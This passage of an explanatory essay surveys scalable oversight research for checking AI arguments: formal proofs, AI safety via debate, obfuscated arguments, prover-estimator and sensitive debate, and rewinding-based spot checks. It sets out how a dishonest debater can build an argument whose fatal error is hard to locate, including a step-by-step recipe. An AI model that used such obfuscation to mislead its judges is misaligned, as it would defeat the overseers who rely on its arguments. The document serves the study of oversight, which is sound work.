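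The same approach now works for ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total length in its title, an average of about 1.5 million lines per library.

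Even after a proof has been checked, readers must still judge whether it proves the statement they care about. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem because the statement is short: no positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any integer *n* greater than 2. A reader only needs to confirm that the formal version matches it.

Statements about software are harder to judge. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs show that 239 test programs won't crash on inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, given a model of a particular kind of processor running Linux. A library could meet that guarantee and still return wrong results, and the guarantee depends on the model matching the real machine.

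Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the right statement, model and assumptions. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of expertise, but that doesn't affect the logic. The proof checker examines every inference but none of the assumptions, so people should focus their own checking on the assumptions.

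Formalizing the outage explanation would help by forcing someone to write down the premises it leaves out, including the assumption that the two clocks agree, because the program would reject the argument without them. The program would then confirm that the conclusion follows. But "nothing else changed" would be one of the premises, and the program would accept it without checking any records.

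## What happens when nobody can locate the flaw?

A model can detect that an argument is wrong without being able to locate the error, and in that case checking the weakest-looking step reveals almost nothing. Researchers testing AI debate ran into this problem in 2020. The best approach so far is to reject any argument that a few hidden errors could overturn, instead of asking for the faulty step. This also rules out some sound arguments.

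### Debate as targeted checking

In debate, two AI models argue about a claim and a person judges between them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this method for training models on questions too complicated for people to judge directly.

In many versions of debate, one model supports its claim with several subclaims, and the other disputes one of them. The first model then supports that subclaim with further subclaims, and so on until the judge can settle the dispute. If every claim has ten subclaims and the debate goes four levels deep, the full argument has 10,000 claims at the bottom, but the judge rules on only one.

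*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from code review. One model writes a large change to a program, and a second model reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library function. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a version that differs from the documentation. The judge only has to look up which version is installed.

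Debate is a form of targeted checking in which the opponent chooses the step to check. A single check is enough if the opponent knows where the flaw is. The original theory guarantees this by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power, which real models don't have.

### An error that both sides know about

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. One debater defended the right answer to a physics problem and the other defended a wrong one. The problems were about things such as icebergs, a ball on a string and a circular train track. Judges had to pass a critical reasoning test but also get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the problems would be hard for them.

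At first, dishonest debaters dodged questions or relied on ambiguous wording. The researchers changed the rules to prevent this. For example, they let a debater question an opponent's teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate, which made it harder for the opponent to change what a statement meant. Even after all the changes, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

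Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has published. A quick test shows that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know that RSA-2048 isn't prime. The dishonest debater claims that it is, picks some number X, and argues:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. It has no prime factor larger than X, other than itself.

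The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but may not know which. If the debate moves to one of them, the dishonest debater can split its range in two and make the same claim about each half. After ten rounds of halving every range, the argument has 1,024 claims, and at most two are false. To find a false one, the honest debater has to narrow down where a factor lies, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently.

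Barnes and Christiano doubt that this argument would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard. The physics arguments contained no such clue. To build an argument like those, a dishonest debater picks a relevant subclaim that has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer. If the answer is wrong, at least one of those statements must be false, but it's unclear which. Repeating this for both statements gives the error four possible locations, then eight, and so on.

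Honest arguments in the same debates looked similar. Two of them had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. The two sides barely disagreed about the claims at the bottom. At their widest disagreement, one side gave a claim a probability of roughly 100% and the other gave it 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

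Suppose an argument needs 1,000 steps and exactly one is wrong, but nobody has any idea which. Each step then has a 99.9% chance of being right, so no step is weaker than the rest. Under the weakest-link principle that Pollock defends, the argument would score 99.9%, although it is certainly unsound. Checking 20 random steps finds the error 2% of the time, and checking one step 20 times finds it at most 0.1% of the time. Such checks would therefore rarely distinguish this argument from a sound one of the same length.

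These experiments were small. The team's earlier report, *Writeup*, describes testing the rules mostly among the team's own members. When a reader asked whether other experts could find the errors, the researchers replied they had not tested this systematically. But the recipe doesn't depend on physics, and mathematicians have sometimes believed faulty proofs for years.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws, either because it is short or because it would take many flaws to overturn it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, found one way around this limit. If the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, an honest debater can win without excessive computation, and the judge rules on only a few of them. For a large code change, though,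 that would mean documenting in full detail how every piece works.

### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate keeps the narrowing but never asks the second model to find the flaw. The first model, the prover, makes the argument. The second, the estimator, only gives probabilities. In the July 2026 version, a debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes.
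2. The prover states whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they go together. It can say, for example, that each of ten subclaims is 90% likely to be true but that exactly one is false.
4. A program works out what these probabilities imply for the original claim, and compares the result with the estimator's earlier figure.
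5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats from the second step.
6. At the last level, a person judges the remaining claim, and the program compares the estimator's figure with that verdict.

After each comparison, the prover's average reward is:

reward = *w* × *s* × (probability implied by the new figures − earlier probability)

Here *s* is 1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high", and 0 if it said "about right". The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Suppose the estimator gave the code change a 60% chance of being correct, but its figures for the subclaims imply 80%. The prover gains 0.20*w* if it said "too low" and loses 0.20*w* if it said "too high". The weight *w* grows every round, so that an honest prover's gain when it exposes a false estimate outweighs its earlier losses.

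Under these rules, the prover gets almost no reward for an obfuscated argument. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither model can identify which, the estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the error among ten subclaims again, the next estimate is off by about 0.01. To get more reward, the prover would have to identify where the estimator is wrong, but it can't locate the error.

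Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results:

- **Completeness:** A prover that tells the truth can secure a minimum average reward whatever the estimator does, as long as it can answer all its own subclaims and its argument is stable.
- **Soundness:** For any prover, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average reward to roughly that minimum times the share of questions it answers correctly. A prover that is right 80% of the time gets at most about 80% of the minimum. This holds even if its arguments are unstable.

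The soundness result is an average over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee a correct verdict on any one of them. The estimator's computation is "comparable" to the prover's only in a theoretical sense, because the bound in the proof includes a factor of 2³ᑫ for *q* subclaims, which is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The proof also constructs the estimator with a procedure that requires the true answers, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not that training would produce one.

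### What makes an argument stable

An argument is stable if small doubts about its subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. A number, ρ, measures how much the doubt can grow. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, however the errors are related.

Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found it effective, and the conclusion is that most of them did. To overturn that conclusion, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the favorable ones, so ρ is 4. If each study has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 20% chance of being wrong, whether there are 30 studies or 3,000.

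For an argument that needs every step, ρ is the number of steps. An argument with 100 steps could be certain to fail even if the doubt about each step is only 1%, because exactly one step could be wrong in every possible case. Backups lower ρ. The outage explanation has four minimal cut sets, because the two payments sources count as one, so its ρ is 4. A short argument can therefore be as stable as a large body of studies, even though one false premise would make it fail.

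The first version of the paper, from 2025, defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to others. This made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who are now coauthors found the mistake. The corrected theorem uses each subclaim's overall probability instead.

### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler method, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The first model splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The second model either shows that ρ is above an agreed limit, in which case the first model loses, or picks a subclaim at random for further debate.

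One example is a claim that most of 99 published papers support some statistical assumption. If the first model cites 66 papers as support but the majority claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must be misdescribed or wrong. Eleven random checks would find one at least 95% of the time. If the model cites only 50 papers, a single bad one could overturn the majority, and 11 checks would find it only 22% of the time. The rules therefore don't allow the 50-paper argument, even if all 50 papers are sound.

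The second model only has to work out how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not which subclaim is false. That dependence determines how often it should pick each one. For the outage explanation, it would pick each of the four branches a quarter of the time. If the explanation fails, at least one branch is false, so the model has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false branch.

The chance of catching a false claim over *d* levels is at least 1/ρᵈ per debate. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 debates would catch a false claim 95% of the time. With 99 subclaims at each level, checking everything would take about 970,000 judgments. The 1/ρᵈ guarantee holds for every individual question, unlike the soundness result for prover-estimator debate.

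Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do fundamentally better if its only access to human judgment is asking people questions. That limit applies to the worst case, where nothing indicates where the error is. The shop's owner has more reason to doubt "nothing else changed" than the installation time, and should use that information instead of picking branches at random.

### How much does this solve?

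Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) summarized the original version of the paper online in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, and Barnes responded in the comments. She praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also called the paper's title, which refers to avoiding obfuscation, a bit misleading. Irving agreed. The 2026 version keeps the title, although its abstract describes the work only as mitigating the problem.

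Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on debate, asked why the result wasn't a bigger advance, since dishonest arguments no longer win. Barnes replied that it had always been possible to reject every argument that might be obfuscated. The problem she and Christiano described was telling honest arguments apart from dishonest ones that look the same, and she didn't think the new protocol solved their examples.

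Another commenter, Thomas Kwa, asked which claims might lack a stable argument. Barnes pointed to any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. She was responding to the original definition of stability, but such long arguments also have a high ρ under the corrected one. She saw some room for optimism, since the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence, and obfuscated arguments may be harder to construct in practice than her recipe suggests.

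Commenters also exposed two assumptions. Gurkenglas asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving answered that the two are meant to be the same model or similar ones, and that the result wouldn't hold if the prover were much stronger. Charlie Steiner asked about judges with a consistent bias, such as rating pleasant claims as more probable. Irving acknowledged that this could break the method.

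Both sides thus accept that the protocol gives up some true conclusions to avoid accepting false ones, but they don't know how many it gives up. The loss is small if most important conclusions have stable arguments, but these papers offer proofs rather than measurements. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) therefore lists stability as an assumption the protocol depends on.

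### Proofs in which errors spread

In one setting, a checker can detect an error without knowing where to look. Computer scientists proved in the 1990s that any solution a program can check efficiently can be rewritten in a redundant form called a probabilistically checkable proof. Reading three randomly chosen bits of the rewritten version has a fixed chance of exposing a false solution, however long the solution is. If that chance were 25%, 20 separate tests would miss a false solution only 0.3% of the time.

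This works because the rewriting spreads every error. For example, a simple code for three bits lists all eight ways of choosing some, all or none of them, and records whether each choice contains an odd number of 1s. Changing one of the original bits changes four of the eight entries, because half of the choices include that bit. With 100 bits, changing one still changes half of the entries, but the table would be impossibly long, so practical versions use more compact codes. They must also include a test that the table is a valid encoding of a correct solution.

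In an ordinary explanation, an error in one sentence doesn't show up in the others. If "nothing else changed" is false, the sentences about the installation time and the release notes are still true and give no hint of the problem. Asking a model to rewrite the explanation with more redundancy wouldn't help, because the model could repeat the false sentence ten times without contradicting anything else.

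The rewriting also requires an exact definition of a correct step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the theorem fails when checking a step means consulting a black box, such as a person's judgment. No encoding of the outage explanation can show what is in the shop's records. Formal proofs have exact rules, but a computer can usually check every step of them anyway.

Some of the benefit is available without special encoding if the conclusion would hold despite some errors. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, show that spot checks on a single model are then enough, without an opposing debater. They suggest creating this tolerance by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This works only to the extent that the answers are independent, and repeated verdicts from language models often share mistakes. If the conclusion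 depends on every answer being right, efficient checking is impossible in general.

Guan, Kalai and colleagues tested a more efficient version in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026). The system being checked prepares an encoded record of its work, and the verifier returns the system to that saved state before each question, so no answer can depend on the other questions. In a trial on calculations using up to 67 million answers from a small image classifier, the verifier needed to check only about 76. The researchers had built those calculations to tolerate errors, which nobody has done for a typical explanation.

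### When a model can't find its weak point

A model that must always name one load-bearing step will name one even when it cannot locate the flaw. It should also be able to report that the argument is probably wrong somewhere, or that no step stands out. The estimator's format allows this, because the estimator can assign a high probability to each step and a low probability to all of them being true.

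Training could reward such reports without making "I can't tell" an easy excuse. Barnes and Christiano scored debaters' probabilities with a rule that pays best, on average, for honest ones. Suppose one of ten steps is wrong, and the score is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that step:

| Report | Score |
|---|---|
| 90% on the step that is wrong | −0.11 |
| 10% on each step | −2.30 |
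| 90% on a sound step, the rest spread evenly | −4.50 |

A model that can locate the error scores best by identifying the step. If it is only guessing, putting 90% probability on one step would give it an average score of about −4.1, so it would score better by reporting that it can't locate the error.

A long argument can deserve little confidence even if no step looks suspicious, because small doubts about each step add up. Li and colleagues recommend suspicion when an argument is highly sensitive to single pieces of evidence and each step relies on imprecise human judgment. But a computer-checked proof can have millions of steps and still be reliable, because the chance of an error in each is close to zero. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using formal proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate for the rest.

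A model that can't find the weak point can also look for evidence that doesn't depend on the same steps. If removing the shop's update fixes the fault, for example, the engineers could reinstall it on a test server. If the fault returns, the case against the update depends less on the assumption that nothing else changed.
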